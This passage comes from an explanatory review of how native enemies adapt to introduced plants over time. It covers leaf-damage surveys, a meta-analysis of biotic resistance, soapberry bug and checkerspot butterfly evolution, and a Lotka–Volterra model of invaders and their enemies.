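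The Bayes factor is not conclusive either, because it depends on what effect sizes the researchers considered plausible in advance. They assumed that the slope was probably between −4 and 4. If they entered dates as plain years, a realistic slope would be far smaller. For instance, a slope of 0.005 a year would raise the odds of damage by about 65% in a century, yet the Bayes factor could still favour no effect. The survey is therefore good evidence that established introduced plants suffer about as much leaf damage as native plants, but it provides little evidence on whether that damage rose over time.

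On Moʻorea, insects had damaged 3.89% of the leaf area on four invasive plants, 8.69% on four introduced plants that have not spread aggressively, and 13.43% on four native plants. Most of the less aggressive plants were introduced much earlier than the invasive ones, so leaf damage at first appears to rise with time.

But time since arrival cannot explain the difference in damage between two of the plants in *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores*. Golden dewdrop (*Duranta erecta*) and lantana belong to the same family, which has no known native members in the islands, and both probably arrived in the same period, after European contact. Golden dewdrop has about as much damage as the native plants and has not become invasive there. Lantana is invasive and had the least damage of all 12 species. If early attack by local herbivores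 stopped golden dewdrop from spreading, as the paper suggests, we could mistake differences between species that appeared soon after arrival for the effect of centuries in the islands.

### A dip and a recovery in 240 experiments

Other experiments measure how well the plants do instead of how much damage they suffer. Sheppard, Brian and colleagues pooled 240 experiments on biotic resistance in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (2026). Biotic resistance is the reduction of an introduced plant's performance by the species already living in a place. Some experimenters grew introduced plants with and without native competitors, herbivores or soil organisms. Others compared plots with many native species and plots with few. They measured growth, survival, reproduction or, in a few cases, population growth.

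Native communities substantially reduced the performance of introduced plants, by 0.77 standard deviations on average. Competition from native plants had the strongest effect, followed by enemies above ground, mostly herbivores. Enemies in the soil had no consistent effect, perhaps because most of the soil experiments could not separate harmful organisms from helpful ones.

Sheppard and colleagues also found dates of first record in the region for many of the plants, which gave residence times of 6 to 523 years. In the curve they fitted to these data, resistance weakened with residence time up to about 200 years and then grew stronger again.

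The statistical support for this curve is borderline. A test of whether a curve fitted better than a straight line gave P = 0.048, and a test of the curved term gave P = 0.051. Both test for the same curvature in the same data, so neither adds support to the other. A few different experiments in the dataset could have moved both values clearly above or below the usual threshold of 0.05. The recovery is also less certain than the dip, because the median residence time was 140 years and fewer than half of the dated observations lie beyond the turning point.

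Even if the curve is real, it may have little to do with enemies. Of the 240 studies, 116 examined competition, 90 examined enemies above ground and 35 examined enemies in the soil. Native plants that became better competitors after two centuries beside an invader could produce the recovery without any change in herbivores or pathogens. Sheppard and colleagues found no significant difference between the curves for the different kinds of resistance, but a difference would be very hard to detect when the pattern is barely detectable in all the data together.

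Sheppard and colleagues raise two further doubts. The curve may come from mixing habitats in which resistance changes in different ways. People have also introduced different kinds of plants in different periods, so the older species may be weaker competitors. Other comparisons across species have found that resistance increased steadily with residence time or did not change. The researchers' own mathematical model of invaders and native enemies produces a similar dip and recovery, but it shows only that such a pattern could arise.

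The dip is also hard to reconcile with Hawkes's results. If enemies catch up with a plant mainly between 50 and 200 years after its introduction, their contribution to resistance should be growing while the curve shows total resistance falling. Both could be true if competition from native plants weakened at the same time, perhaps because the invaders evolved to compete better. No study has yet measured both changes in the same set of plants.

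### Why the results differ

Damage may hold steady as the list of enemies grows because a few enemy species can eat as much as many. The *Global Study* suggests that native herbivores may feed heavily once they accept a new plant, so that introduced plants lose as much leaf as native ones, but to fewer species. Black cherry, by contrast, had more insect species than bird cherry but no more leaf damage. On Moʻorea, the invaders had both fewer types of damage and less damage overall. Nobody has shown that a few heavy feeders usually make up for the missing species.

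Average damage to a new species can also look normal if herbivores strip the few plants they find and leave most of the population free of enemies. To check for this, the *Global Study* used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every plant has the same damage and approaches 1 if all the damage is on one plant. The coefficient averaged 0.58 for native plants, 0.59 for introduced plants that were not invasive, and 0.60 for invaders. Herbivores therefore seem to spread their feeding about as evenly over introduced plants as over native ones.

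Release from enemies may also end before most studies begin, perhaps within the 50 years that Dickie and colleagues cite. This could explain the result of the *Global Study*, in which most of the introduced plants arrived in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and none after 2000. It does not explain why well-established European weeds in Australia still had far less damage than in Europe. It also does not explain the pattern in Michigan, where the plants had been present for roughly 80 to 180 years and insect damage was still higher on the older introductions. Release probably ends early for some plants, but 50 years cannot be a general limit.

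The choice of comparison accounts for some of the remaining disagreement between studies, as it does for counts of enemies. Hawkes found that introduced plants had less herbivore damage than the same species in their native range, but about as much as related native plants. This could explain why Xirocostas and colleagues found a large difference and the *Global Study* did not.

However, the *Global Study* also includes ten species surveyed in both their native and introduced ranges, and damage on these did not differ either. Ten species is a small sample, and the two studies chose their plants differently. Xirocostas and colleagues left out plants that people were controlling in Australia by deliberately introducing their enemies. Including those plants would have reduced the enemy release they measured. The researchers also had no native Australian plants for comparison, so they cannot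 rule out that herbivores were eating less of everything at the Australian sites that season.

Single-season surveys are a problem throughout this literature. Schultheis describes a garden experiment by Agrawal and Kotanen in which introduced plants suffered more herbivory than native plants in one year and less in another. If a comparison can reverse from one year to the next in the same garden, a gradual trend over a century will be hard to detect in surveys that sample each plant population once.

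Plants can also respond to their enemies. Himalayan balsam is an invader in Europe, and Gruntman and colleagues (2017) compared populations of it up to 85 years old. They found that the older ones resisted herbivores better, which Sheppard and colleagues attribute to growing attack by native herbivores. In such a case, damage could stay level for decades while the plants put more and more into defence, which might slow their growth or reduce the number of seeds they produced. A survey of leaves would miss these effects.

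Finally, the leaf surveys and the Michigan garden experiment do not show which species ate the plants. Schultheis could not tell which insects in the Michigan field were native and thought they were probably a mix of native and introduced species. Xirocostas and colleagues did not identify the herbivores, and the damage types on Moʻorea indicate how an insect feeds but not its species. Even a clear rise in damage over a century would therefore not show whether native insects had adapted to the plant or its old enemies had arrived from its home range.

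## How do native enemies come to attack a species they have never met?

To live on an introduced species, a native enemy has to meet it, accept it as a host, and then survive and breed on it. Natural selection can then adapt the enemy to the new host, because the individuals that do best on it leave the most offspring. Many enemies attack a newcomer without this adaptation, using abilities they already had.

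An enemy can get stuck at any point. The bird cherry ermine moth, for example, almost never feeds on black cherry in the Dutch dunes, although its caterpillars can probably eat the tree. Schilthuizen and colleagues note that in Poland the same moth went from avoiding black cherry altogether to feeding on it in large numbers in about ten years.

Other enemies accept a newcomer too readily. The falcate orangetip, a butterfly of eastern North America, lays eggs on garlic mustard, an invader from Europe, and sometimes prefers it to native plants. The caterpillars cannot survive on it. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* describes garlic mustard as an "ecological trap", the usual term for a resource that animals choose even though it harms them.

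Natural selection could free an enemy from such a trap in two ways. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* considers native parasitoids that try to use an invasive host but cannot overcome its defences. They could evolve a way around those defences, which would give the invader a new enemy, or they could evolve to avoid the host, which would leave the invader safe from them.

### Attack without evolution

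Biologists call it ecological fitting when an enemy can use a new host because of traits it already had. *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly* lists ecological fitting and adaptation to the plant as the two ways a butterfly can successfully adopt an introduced plant. Ecological fitting can start in the newcomer's first season, while adaptation takes generations.

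Generalists are the most likely early attackers because they already cope with many kinds of food. In most of the studies reviewed in *Should I Eat or Should I Go?*, grasshoppers preferred introduced plants to native ones. But fewer than 10% of plant-eating insect species are generalists. The rest are specialised to some degree, so a plant with no close native relatives tends to start with few insects, according to *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions*.

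Fungi can also move onto new plants quickly. In a coastal grassland, ecologists placed introduced plant species that were new to the area and used DNA to identify the fungi in their leaves. Nearly half of the 342 types of fungus turned up only once. Of the remaining 181, the typical type had colonised four of the new species, and 19 had colonised at least half. These fungi had no time to evolve in response to the plants. However, finding a fungus in a leaf doesn't show that it causes disease, and many leaf fungi are harmless.

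Damage to leaves from Moʻorea suggests that insects can chew a new host from the outside more easily than they can pierce its leaves or live inside them. *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores* recorded 79 types of damage on twelve plants. Fourteen types occurred on all twelve, and most of these were made by insects chewing from the outside. Another 30 each occurred on only one plant, and most of these came from insects that pierce the leaf or live inside it. A gall-forming insect must lay its eggs in exactly the right tissue, and its young must then develop there, so a new host is harder for it to use than for a caterpillar that chews the edge of a leaf. These counts may exaggerate the contrast, though, because different insects can leave the same chewing marks.

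### Relatives of native hosts

A specialist can also attack a newcomer without evolving first if the newcomer is similar enough to its usual host. Related plants often share defensive chemicals, leaf structure and the scents that insects use to find them. How closely an introduced plant is related to native plants should therefore help predict which native enemies attack it.

Oaks provide some of the best evidence. In 2009 Ian Pearse and Andrew Hipp reported on a collection of oaks from around the world growing in Davis, California, where the valley oak was the only native oak. Foreign oaks more closely related to the valley oak had more damage from insects that chew or mine leaves. The trees all grew at one site, so differences in climate or local insects could not explain the pattern.

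Pearse and Hipp (2014), in *Native plant diversity increases herbivory to non-natives*, then compared large collections of foreign oaks across the United States. The foreign trees had more leaf damage in regions with more native oak species. More native oak species should support more kinds of oak-feeding insect, making it more likely that one already feeds on a tree similar to the newcomer. Regions rich in oaks may also differ in climate, so this result is more convincing alongside the one from Davis than alone.

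Relatedness can matter even after relatives have been apart for a very long time. Eastern Asia and eastern North America share many groups of plants whose ancestors once had connected ranges. *Long biogeographic separation corresponds with fewer herbivores on eastern Asian plants* (2026) reports that Asian plants introduced to eastern North America had fewer herbivores the longer they had been separated from their American relatives. This is probably because plants become less alike the longer they evolve apart, so fewer American insects can use the Asian species without first adapting.

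The evidence for pathogens comes mainly from records. *Taxonomic similarity, more than contact opportunity, explains novel plant–pathogen associations* (Bufford et al., 2016) examined 150 years of reports from New Zealand of native pathogens on introduced plants and foreign pathogens on native plants. About a third of the plants and pathogens had at least one such new partner. Similarity between the native and introduced plants explained the new pairings better than opportunities for contact did.

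Contact seemed to matter more than similarity in Mitchell and colleagues' North American data, but their totals included old enemies from Europe. A European rust that arrives on a European thistle can infect it whether or not the thistle resembles any American plant. Bufford and colleagues looked only at plants and enemies that had not evolved together, so similarity should matter more in their data.

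In New Zealand, native plants also had more foreign pathogens than introduced plants had native pathogens.

Schertler and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathogens that people have carried abroad. Most of the new pairings of pathogen and host involved widespread generalists, and most of the new hosts belonged to plant groups that the pathogen was already known to infect. New pairings were also more likely where the local plants were related to the pathogen's known hosts. These pathogens had mostly reached more plants of the kind they could already infect, which requires little or no evolution.

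How closely an introduced plant is related to native plants only roughly predicts how much native enemies will attack it. In a garden experiment, introduced plants had less leaf damage by late summer if they were, on average, more distantly related to the native members of their own plant family. Relatedness to the closest native species predicted damage less well, and average relatedness to all the native plants did not predict it. The pattern disappeared in wild populations, probably because conditions varied so much from site to site. On Moʻorea, insects also feed heavily on golden dewdrop, even though it has no close native relatives there.

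### Traits that make a plant vulnerable

Two equally distant newcomers can also differ in how suitable they are as hosts. Fahey, Koyama and Antunes (2022), in *Vulnerability of non-native invasive plants to novel pathogen attack*, reviewed the traits associated with susceptibility to disease and used them in a statistical model to predict which invaders new pathogens would harm. An earlier version, *Susceptibility of non-native invasive plants to novel pathogen attack*, explains the reasoning. A plant's ability to resist pathogens or tolerate infection is closely tied to its other traits. Ecologists have already measured those traits in thousands of species, so they could estimate an invader's vulnerability before any disease appeared.

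Fast-growing plants with nitrogen-rich leaves are usually better hosts for pathogens and herbivores than slow-growing ones, a claim for which ecologists now cite the review and several older studies. Such leaves are more nutritious, and fast growers tend to put fewer resources into tough tissue. Many invaders are plants of this kind, and they also tend to become abundant, which makes it easier for a pathogen to spread between them. So some of the traits that help a plant invade may also make it a good host for the enemies it meets later.

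Fast-growing plants can replace lost leaves quickly, so being good hosts may not harm them much. Some ecologists argue that many introduced plants lose little from enemy damage, but the studies that Chun and colleagues pooled suggest the opposite for invaders.

### Soapberry bugs and balloon vines

Soapberry bugs provide the clearest evidence that native enemies evolve in response to an introduced plant. These insects push a long, thin beak through the wall of a fruit to feed on the seeds inside. The best beak length depends on how far the seeds are from the wall.

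In Australia the native soapberry bug *Leptocoris tagalicus* feeds on the seeds of native trees with fairly small fruits. Balloon vine, a climber from tropical America, became a widespread weed in eastern Australia during the twentieth century. Its fruits are large and inflated, and many bugs cannot reach the seeds at the centre. In 2005 Scott Carroll and colleagues compared museum specimens with living bugs and found that the beaks of bugs on the vine had become about 5 to 10% longer in 30 to 40 years. That is roughly 60 to 120 generations, at two or three a year.

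In feeding trials, bugs from the vine attacked the vine's seeds at nearly twice the rate of bugs from a native tree. A 5 to 10% difference in beak length could have such a large effect because a bug can't feed on a seed that its beak doesn't quite reach. A change that is hard to see without a microscope may therefore let an enemy population do much more damage.

Carroll (2007), in *Natives adapting to invasive species*, describes how soapberry bugs evolved substantially on introduced plants in both Australia and North America. The Florida bugs are a different species from the Australian ones and changed in the opposite direction. Their native host in the south of the state is a balloon vine with large fruits. In the mid-twentieth century, gardeners began planting an Asian golden rain tree with much flatter pods. The bugs that moved onto it now have beaks averaging about 6.9 mm, compared with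 9.3 mm on the native vine. The beaks shortened over about 100 generations, by an average of about 0.024 mm, or a quarter of one percent, per generation.

Changes in beak length in both directions are strong evidence for natural selection. If warmer weather or better food had made the insects grow larger, beaks should have lengthened on both continents. Four kinds of tropical American balloon vine now grow wild in Australia, which allows a further check. According to *Reticulate macro- and microevolution in an Australian soapberry bug*, three of them have much larger fruits than the native hosts, and the bugs on these have evolved longer beaks. The fourth has fruits that do not inflate, and its bugs have shorter beaks.

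The same research showed that the genes behind the longest beaks came from interbreeding between two distantly related races of the bug, which had shorter beaks and lived on different native hosts. This suggests that a native enemy can adapt quickly if it already has enough genetic variation, perhaps because it uses several native hosts. An enemy without that variation would have to wait for new mutations.

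### Insects on Chinese tallow tree

Chinese tallow tree is often cited as another example of rapid adaptation, although researchers measured the effect on the plant rather than a change in an enemy. In *Rapid adaptation of insect herbivores to an invasive plant* (2006), Siemann and colleagues used feeding tests and garden plots in places the tree had reached at different times. Insects did the most damage, and the trees performed worst, where tallow had been present longest. The researchers concluded that release from enemies had helped the tree at first, but that insects had since built up and reduced the benefit.

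People introduced the tree to Savannah, Georgia, in 1772 and to the Gulf Coast around 1900, so the insects near Savannah have lived with it almost 130 years longer. That is about 130 more generations for a species that breeds once a year, and several times as many for one that breeds all summer.

Because higher damage coincided with poorer performance, this is stronger evidence than a survey of leaves. Despite its title, the study does not show that the insects evolved. More insect species may have found the tree in the older areas, or the same species may have become more numerous after decades of extra food. To show adaptation, researchers would need to collect one insect species from old and new tallow areas, raise both groups in the same conditions, and compare how well they grew on identical leaves.

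The Atlantic and Gulf coasts also differ in climate and native insects, so damage could differ even if the tree had arrived on both coasts in the same year. Wild trees in the two regions have different origins too. Genetic work cited in *An experimental test of the EICA hypothesis in multiple ranges* traces the Savannah introduction to southern China and the later one to eastern China. Planting seeds from known sources, as Siemann and colleagues did, helps account for the trees' origins but not for the differences between the coasts.

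### Learning, plasticity and evolution

An enemy can get better at using a new host without evolving. An insect may learn to accept a plant after encountering it repeatedly. Its body may also develop differently on a new food without any change in its genes, which biologists call plasticity. Both can make a difference within one lifetime, while evolution changes a population's genes over generations and usually needs many of them to produce a large change. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that native species may respond to an invader through plasticity at first, and that this can help genetic adaptation to follow.

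Plasticity can even pass from mother to offspring, which makes it easy to mistake for evolution. *Dissecting the evolutionary impacts of plant invasions* (2007) describes a native seed beetle, *Stator limbatus*, whose young vary in how well they survive on a new host. Their survival depends mainly on which plant the mother encounters while her eggs are maturing, because the plant affects the eggs' size and composition. If researchers collected beetles from an old host and a new one and tested their young straight away, the two groups might differ even if they were genetically identical.

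Biologists get around this by raising insects from both hosts on the same food, ideally for two generations or more. Differences that remain are probably genetic. When Carroll and colleagues raised Florida soapberry bugs from both hosts in the same conditions, their beak lengths still differed. Nobody has shown the same for the ermine moth in Poland. Its change within a decade could be evolution, or the moths may have become so numerous that they ran out of bird cherry and had to try something else.

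The leaf beetle that moved from rowan to black cherry in the Netherlands is harder to classify. Beetles from the two trees prefer different hosts, which suggests that the population on black cherry has begun to change. But biologists who compared 380 beetles at 119 points in the genome found only weak differences between the two groups. The beetles may still interbreed freely while a few genes for host preference diverge, or experience may shape much of the preference. The biologists also warned that cutting down black cherry by hand could slow the insects' adaptation to it and so delay the tree's decline.

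### A butterfly that adapted and died out

Adapting to an introduced plant can be disastrous for the enemy. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan spent more than 30 years studying Edith's checkerspot, a native butterfly, in an isolated meadow on a cattle ranch in Nevada. Its caterpillars originally fed on blue-eyed Mary (*Collinsia parviflora*), a small native annual. Ribwort plantain, a European weed that came to America in hay, probably reached Nevada more than a century ago and did well under grazing.

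The plantain suited the caterpillars from the start. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) reports that the caterpillars developed more slowly on it but survived better than on the native plant, blue-eyed Mary. A female that took longer to grow could lay more eggs, but on blue-eyed Mary her young were more likely to run out of food, because the plant dies back early in the season. Plantain lives for years and stays green longer, which removed this trade-off.

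The first steps therefore involved ecological fitting, and evolution later changed where females chose to lay their eggs. Singer and Parmesan had already recorded a growing preference for plantain in the 1980s. By 2005 every butterfly in the meadow depended on it. Edith's checkerspot has one generation a year, so the switch was complete only about 20 to 25 generations after researchers first noticed it.

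That year the cattle left. Grass grew up around the plantain and shaded it, cooling the caterpillars, which need warmth. By 2008 the butterfly population was extinct. Blue-eyed Mary grew in drier spots that the taller grass did not affect, so the butterflies would probably have survived if they had not adapted so quickly, according to the University of Plymouth, where both researchers worked.

Singer and Parmesan had predicted this in 1993. Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm* recounts their warning that people can change farming practices even faster than the butterflies can evolve. The grass soon thinned again, but the researchers saw no checkerspots between 2008 and 2012. New ones colonised the meadow in 2013 and 2014, and they fed only on blue-eyed Mary.

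Populations of Edith's checkerspot independently switched host plants six times in 50 years of observation, according to Singer's *A poison'd chalice tale*. Taylor's checkerspot, another form of the species, now depends on plantain in the Pacific Northwest and is critically endangered. *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions* (Severns and Guzman-Martinez, 2021) describes a European plantain disease that reached the butterfly's sites in the mid-2000s. It kills the leaves for about 60 days in winter, when the caterpillars need them. The only native food plant available then is blue-eyed Mary, which is rare where Taylor's checkerspot lives.

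When the butterfly went extinct, the plantain in Nevada lost an enemy it had gained over many decades. A native enemy that adapts to an introduced plant therefore may not put lasting pressure on it, particularly if the enemy gives up its old host and depends on the new one alone.

### How invaders evolve in response

Introduced plants evolve too. A plant with few enemies gains little from putting resources into defence, so selection may favour individuals that put more into growth. This is the basis of the "evolution of increased competitive ability" (EICA) hypothesis. If enemies then gather, selection should favour defence again.

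The tallow tree gives some support to the first part. In tests by Siemann and colleagues, trees grown from American seed survived better than trees grown from Asian seed, which they considered consistent with evolution under light attack. *An experimental test of the EICA hypothesis in multiple ranges*, which compared trees in China, Hawaii and Texas, found that invasive populations outperformed native ones whether or not the researchers suppressed insects. So the American trees' advantage does not seem to disappear as soon as insects attack them.

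Older Himalayan balsam populations in Europe are more resistant to herbivores than younger ones, which is better evidence for the second part. In *Evolution of plant defences along an invasion chronosequence* (2017), Gruntman and colleagues also grew plants from the native range in the same garden, and these too resisted herbivores better than the younger European populations did. This pattern fits plants losing defences soon after introduction, then recovering them as attacks increased. Balsam lives for one year, so the oldest European populations had gone through about 85 generations.

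However, a weakness of the age comparison is that nobody measured attacks on the older populations throughout those 85 years, and populations of different ages also grow in different places. If balsam spread into a region with a different climate, the climate rather than time could have changed its defences.

Introduced plants may also differ from native ones because of the traits their founders had. Ecologists compared an East Asian plant with its introduced populations in Europe and North America. The introduced plants differed from Chinese populations in their resistance to herbivores, but not from Japanese ones. The introduced plants probably came from Japan, so their founders may have brought their defences with them. Comparing them only with Chinese plants would have suggested that they had evolved rapidly after their introduction.

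Generalist insects can also be put off by an introduced plant that has lived alongside them for some time. *Rapid evolution of Medicago polymorpha during invasion shifts interactions* reports that in tests the soybean looper, a caterpillar native to the Americas, preferred burclover leaves from Eurasia to those from populations that had spent less than 500 years in the Americas. The American populations may have evolved to be less palatable to local insects, although the origin of the founders could matter here too.

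Soil pathogens may be involved in similar changes. *Eco-evolutionary shifts in interactions* (2026) reports that changes in horseweed's relationship with suspected soil pathogens coincided with changes in its performance. Horseweed is a North American plant that has spread around the world. The paper highlights the build-up of generalist pathogens, which ecologists have studied less than the loss of specialists.

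A plant that regains its defences against an old enemy can become less able to tolerate other stresses. Common ragweed has met one of its old specialist insect herbivores again in part of its introduced range. *Rapid evolutionary trade‐offs between resistance to herbivory and tolerance to abiotic stress* compares ragweed populations that have faced the insect for different lengths of time. Those with longer exposure resisted it better but tolerated drought less well. The insect could therefore limit where ragweed grows even after the plant has evolved resistance to it. Not all invaders respond this way, however. *No evidence that rapid adaptation impedes biological control of an invasive plant* (2020) examines another plant, to which people had deliberately reintroduced an old enemy, and reports no adaptation that hindered control.

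Two recent meta-analyses tested whether these cases reflect a general pattern. Yi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Specialist reassociation and residence time modulate the evolution of defense*, pooled 367 comparisons between native and introduced populations of 35 invasive plants. They tested the shifting defence hypothesis, which predicts that invaders will evolve weaker resistance to the specialists they left behind, stronger resistance to the generalists they still face, and greater tolerance of damage.

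Residence time and the return of specialists both affected several kinds of defence, including chemicals that make leaves harder to digest. The clearest test used only plants that had long been in their new region and had not been exposed to their old specialists again. Compared with native populations, these plants had weaker resistance to specialists and greater tolerance of damage from both specialists and generalists, as the hypothesis predicts. Their resistance to generalists, however, was about the same as that of native populations.

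Resistance and tolerance affect native enemies differently. A resistant plant gives an insect less food or poisons it, so insects that can overcome the defence have an advantage. A tolerant plant grows back after the insect feeds. An invader that evolves tolerance could therefore keep its new enemies and show just as much damage as before, but lose fewer seeds to that damage.

Gruntman and Segev (2024), in *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants*, examined how invaders' traits change with time since introduction. They expected defence to be higher in older populations, as enemies gathered, and growth to be lower. Most traits did change with time, but defence did not consistently rise or fall, so the recovery in Himalayan balsam is not a general rule. One reason may be that attacks do not increase everywhere. Gruntman and Segev also suggest that climate differences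 along invasion routes could hide the effect of time.

Growth was the only trait that changed consistently, and it changed in the opposite direction from what Gruntman and Segev predicted. Plants from older populations were larger, possibly because long-established invaders grow in dense stands and compete mainly with each other. The researchers conclude that the dominance of these plants may not fade with time.

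## What does a model of invaders and their enemies predict?

When an invader and its enemies are both evolving, reasoning alone can't easily show which will get ahead, so Sheppard and colleagues built a mathematical model alongside their review of experiments. In the model, the invader multiplies almost unchecked at first because native enemies are rare and poorly suited to it. The enemies then become more numerous and better at attacking, and push the invader down to a lower density. The equations show why the enemies fall behind, but do not estimate the delay in years.

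### The two equations

The model is a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predators and prey affect each other's numbers. The invader is the prey and its native enemies are the predators. Sheppard and colleagues took the form used in *Coevolution can reverse predator-prey cycles* (Cortez and Weitz, 2014), which divides each side into types. These can be different species or genetic variants within a species. Invader types differ only in how fast they grow, and enemy types only in how fast they attack.

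For each invader type i and each enemy type j, the equations are

dIᵢ/dt = rᵢIᵢ(1 − Iᵢ/K) − Iᵢ Σⱼ aⱼNⱼ

dNⱼ/dt = c aⱼNⱼ Σᵢ Iᵢ − mNⱼ

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two densities change, and Σ means a sum over all the types. The other symbols are:

- Iᵢ, the density of invader type i
- Nⱼ, the density of enemy type j
- rᵢ, how fast invader type i multiplies when it has plenty of room and no enemies
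- K, the carrying capacity, which is the density at which crowding stops the invader's growth
- aⱼ, the rate at which enemy type j attacks invaders
- c, the amount of new enemy produced from each unit of invader eaten
- m, the death rate of the enemies

The first equation describes the invader's growth, slowed by crowding, minus its losses to all the enemies together. The second describes enemy births, which depend on how much of the invader the enemies eat, minus enemy deaths.

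As printed, the first equation allows each invader type to reach density K on its own, so 30 types could reach a total of 30K. In the simulations, however, total density levels off near K, which suggests that the types share a single limit. The calculations below assume they do.

Sheppard and colleagues used 30 types on each side, with growth rates and attack rates spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The average growth rate and average attack rate both started at 0.5, to represent an invader only partly suited to its new surroundings and enemies with little experience of it. The types themselves stay fixed during a simulation, and the averages change because some types multiply faster than others.

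To measure biotic resistance, the researchers compared the invader's density, I, with its density at the same moment in a simulation that had no enemies and the full variety of invaders, I_max:

biotic resistance = (I_max − I) ÷ I_max

A value of 0 means the invader is as common as it would be without enemies, and 0.8 means it is 80% less common.

### One invader and one enemy

With only one type on each side, the outcome is easy to work out. The enemy population grows at the rate N(caI − m), so it holds steady when births, caI, equal deaths, m. The invader must therefore settle at

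I = m/(ca)

The invader's density cannot stay above K, so enemies persist only if caK is greater than m. Otherwise the enemies die faster than they breed, even when the invader is at density K.

With m = 0.1, c = 0.5 and K = 1, enemies need an attack rate above 0.2 to persist. The three values are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real species. The table shows where both populations settle if the invader's growth rate is 0.5.

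| Attack rate (a) | Density of invader | Density of enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An ecologist who found an enemy with an attack rate of 0.15 feeding on the invader would add it to the list of the invader's enemies, but that enemy makes no lasting difference to the invader's density. Above the threshold, each doubling of the attack rate halves that density.

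The enemies' density is a poor guide to how much they suppress the invader. It is 0.4 both when they barely reduce the invader's density and when they cut it by 80%, because very effective enemies keep their own food scarce.

In this model, the invader's final density does not depend on its growth rate, r. An invader that grows twice as fast settles at the same density and feeds twice as many enemies. Faster growth would help the invader early on, but the larger plants that Gruntman and Segev found in older populations would not guarantee lasting dominance.

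The invader's density can take a while to settle. With an attack rate of 1, it swings above and below 0.2 in cycles of about 32 time units, and each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before. A survey covering only part of the first cycle could record a collapse or resurgence that did not last.

### Why the enemies are late

Enemies fall behind partly because their numbers take time to build up, a delay that involves no evolution. With an attack rate of 0.5, they increase only once the invader's density passes 0.4. If the invader starts at 0.001 and the enemies are too rare to slow it, the invader takes 13 time units to reach that density. Until then the enemies have too little to eat, and their number falls to about 35% of its starting value. They regain their original number at about time 23, when the invader has reached 99% of its carrying capacity.

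Adaptation is slow to start as well. University of Utah's *Quantitative characters III* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the general rule that a trait's average changes at a rate equal to its heritable variance multiplied by the strength of selection on it. Variance measures how much individuals differ, so if they are all alike, selection can't change the average.

In this model, an enemy type grows at a rate of caI − m per head. Two types with attack rates a₁ and a₂ therefore differ in growth by c(a₁ − a₂)I, since both have the same death rate. While the invader is rare, I is close to zero and the better attacker has almost no advantage. Averaged over all the types,

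rate of change in mean attack rate = c × I × variance in a

Selection on the invader works the other way round. Each invader type grows at a rate of r(1 − I/K) per head, minus a loss to enemies that is the same for every type. This gives

rate of change in mean growth rate = (1 − I/K) × variance in r

The term in brackets is close to 1 when the invader is rare, so fast-growing types make up a larger share of the invader population from the start. If the variances are equal, the invader's average growth rate rises almost 200 times as fast as the enemies' average attack rate when the invader is at 1% of its carrying capacity. The two rise equally fast at two-thirds of carrying capacity. At 95%, the enemies' average rises more than nine times as fast as the invader's.

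The mix of enemy types at any moment depends on their total exposure to the invader, which is the invader's density added up over time. Ten time units with the invader at a density of 0.1 change the mix as much as one time unit at a density of 1. In the example above, if the 30 enemy types start out equally common, their average attack rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.55 in the first 13 time units, then reaches 0.81 by time 23.

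If real enemies adapt in this way, an introduced species' residence time is a poor measure of how long its enemies have been under selection. The long period when black cherry was still scarce in Europe would hardly count. Two plants introduced in the same year could also put very different selection pressure on local insects if one stayed rare.

Enemies can respond late to an invader without having adapted to it. According to *Reversed predator–prey cycles are driven by the amplitude of prey oscillations*, predators peak a quarter of a cycle after their prey in simple models, and evolution in either can lengthen the lag. An invader that declines decades after its peak might therefore face more effective enemies or just more of them. Researchers would have to measure the attack rate itself to tell which, as Carroll and colleagues did with soapberry bugs.

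### The simulated invasion

In the full simulation, with 30 types on each side, the invader population quickly grows to near its carrying capacity. Its average growth rate rises fastest during this period, as fast-growing types take over. The enemies start out rare, and then types with progressively higher attack rates increase one after another. Together they reduce the invader population until both populations level off. The enemies' average attack rate rises more gradually than the invader's average growth rate did.

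Biotic resistance rises at first, as enemies increase with the growing food supply, although the invader's own evolution removes much of this early resistance. It then falls, and later rises again as the better attackers take over.

Sheppard and colleagues attribute the drop to the invader approaching its carrying capacity in every version of the simulation, with or without enemies. The drop does not mean that the enemies have become less effective. A similar drop occurs in a simple case where enemies remove the invader at a constant rate of 0.05 per time unit, neither side evolves, and the other numbers are the same as before. Resistance, by the researchers' measure, climbs from 0 to 38% by time 12 and then falls to 10% by time 30, although the enemies never change.

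This happens because a small difference in growth compounds while there is plenty of room, so the attacked population falls well behind the one without enemies. It almost catches up once the population without enemies runs out of room. In this model, early resistance therefore mostly delays the invader, while late resistance causes a lasting drop in its density.

The simulated dip and recovery resemble the 200-year pattern in the experiments that Sheppard and colleagues pooled. They developed the model independently of that result, so they did not design it to fit. But the resemblance only weakly supports the model, because most of the experiments measured plants' performance over a few months, while the simulation tracks how common the invader is in two parallel invasions. In the constant case above, an experiment that measured how much enemies reduced growth would find the same reduction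 at every date, and so no dip.

### What strengthens or weakens the recovery

To find out what drives resistance, Sheppard and colleagues compared a series of simulations. They began with fully varied invaders and no enemies, then added enemies that were all alike. Next they let the enemies vary within species, and then both within and between species. Finally they removed the invaders' variation, first within species and then between species.

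The recovery is weakest when the enemies are all alike and the invaders vary. Identical enemies can still multiply, but their attack rate stays at 0.5, so with the numbers in the table they would never push the invader below 0.4. Enemies that included a type with an attack rate of 1 could eventually bring it down to 0.2. Variation among the invaders weakens the recovery somewhat, because faster-growing types replace more of what the enemies eat while the populations are still changing.

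Enemies catch up more slowly if they vary only within species than if they also vary between species. Based on earlier work on plant traits, the researchers assumed that 75% of the variation lies between species. The average attack rate changes in proportion to the variance, so differences between species initially contribute three times as much to the enemies' improvement as differences within species.

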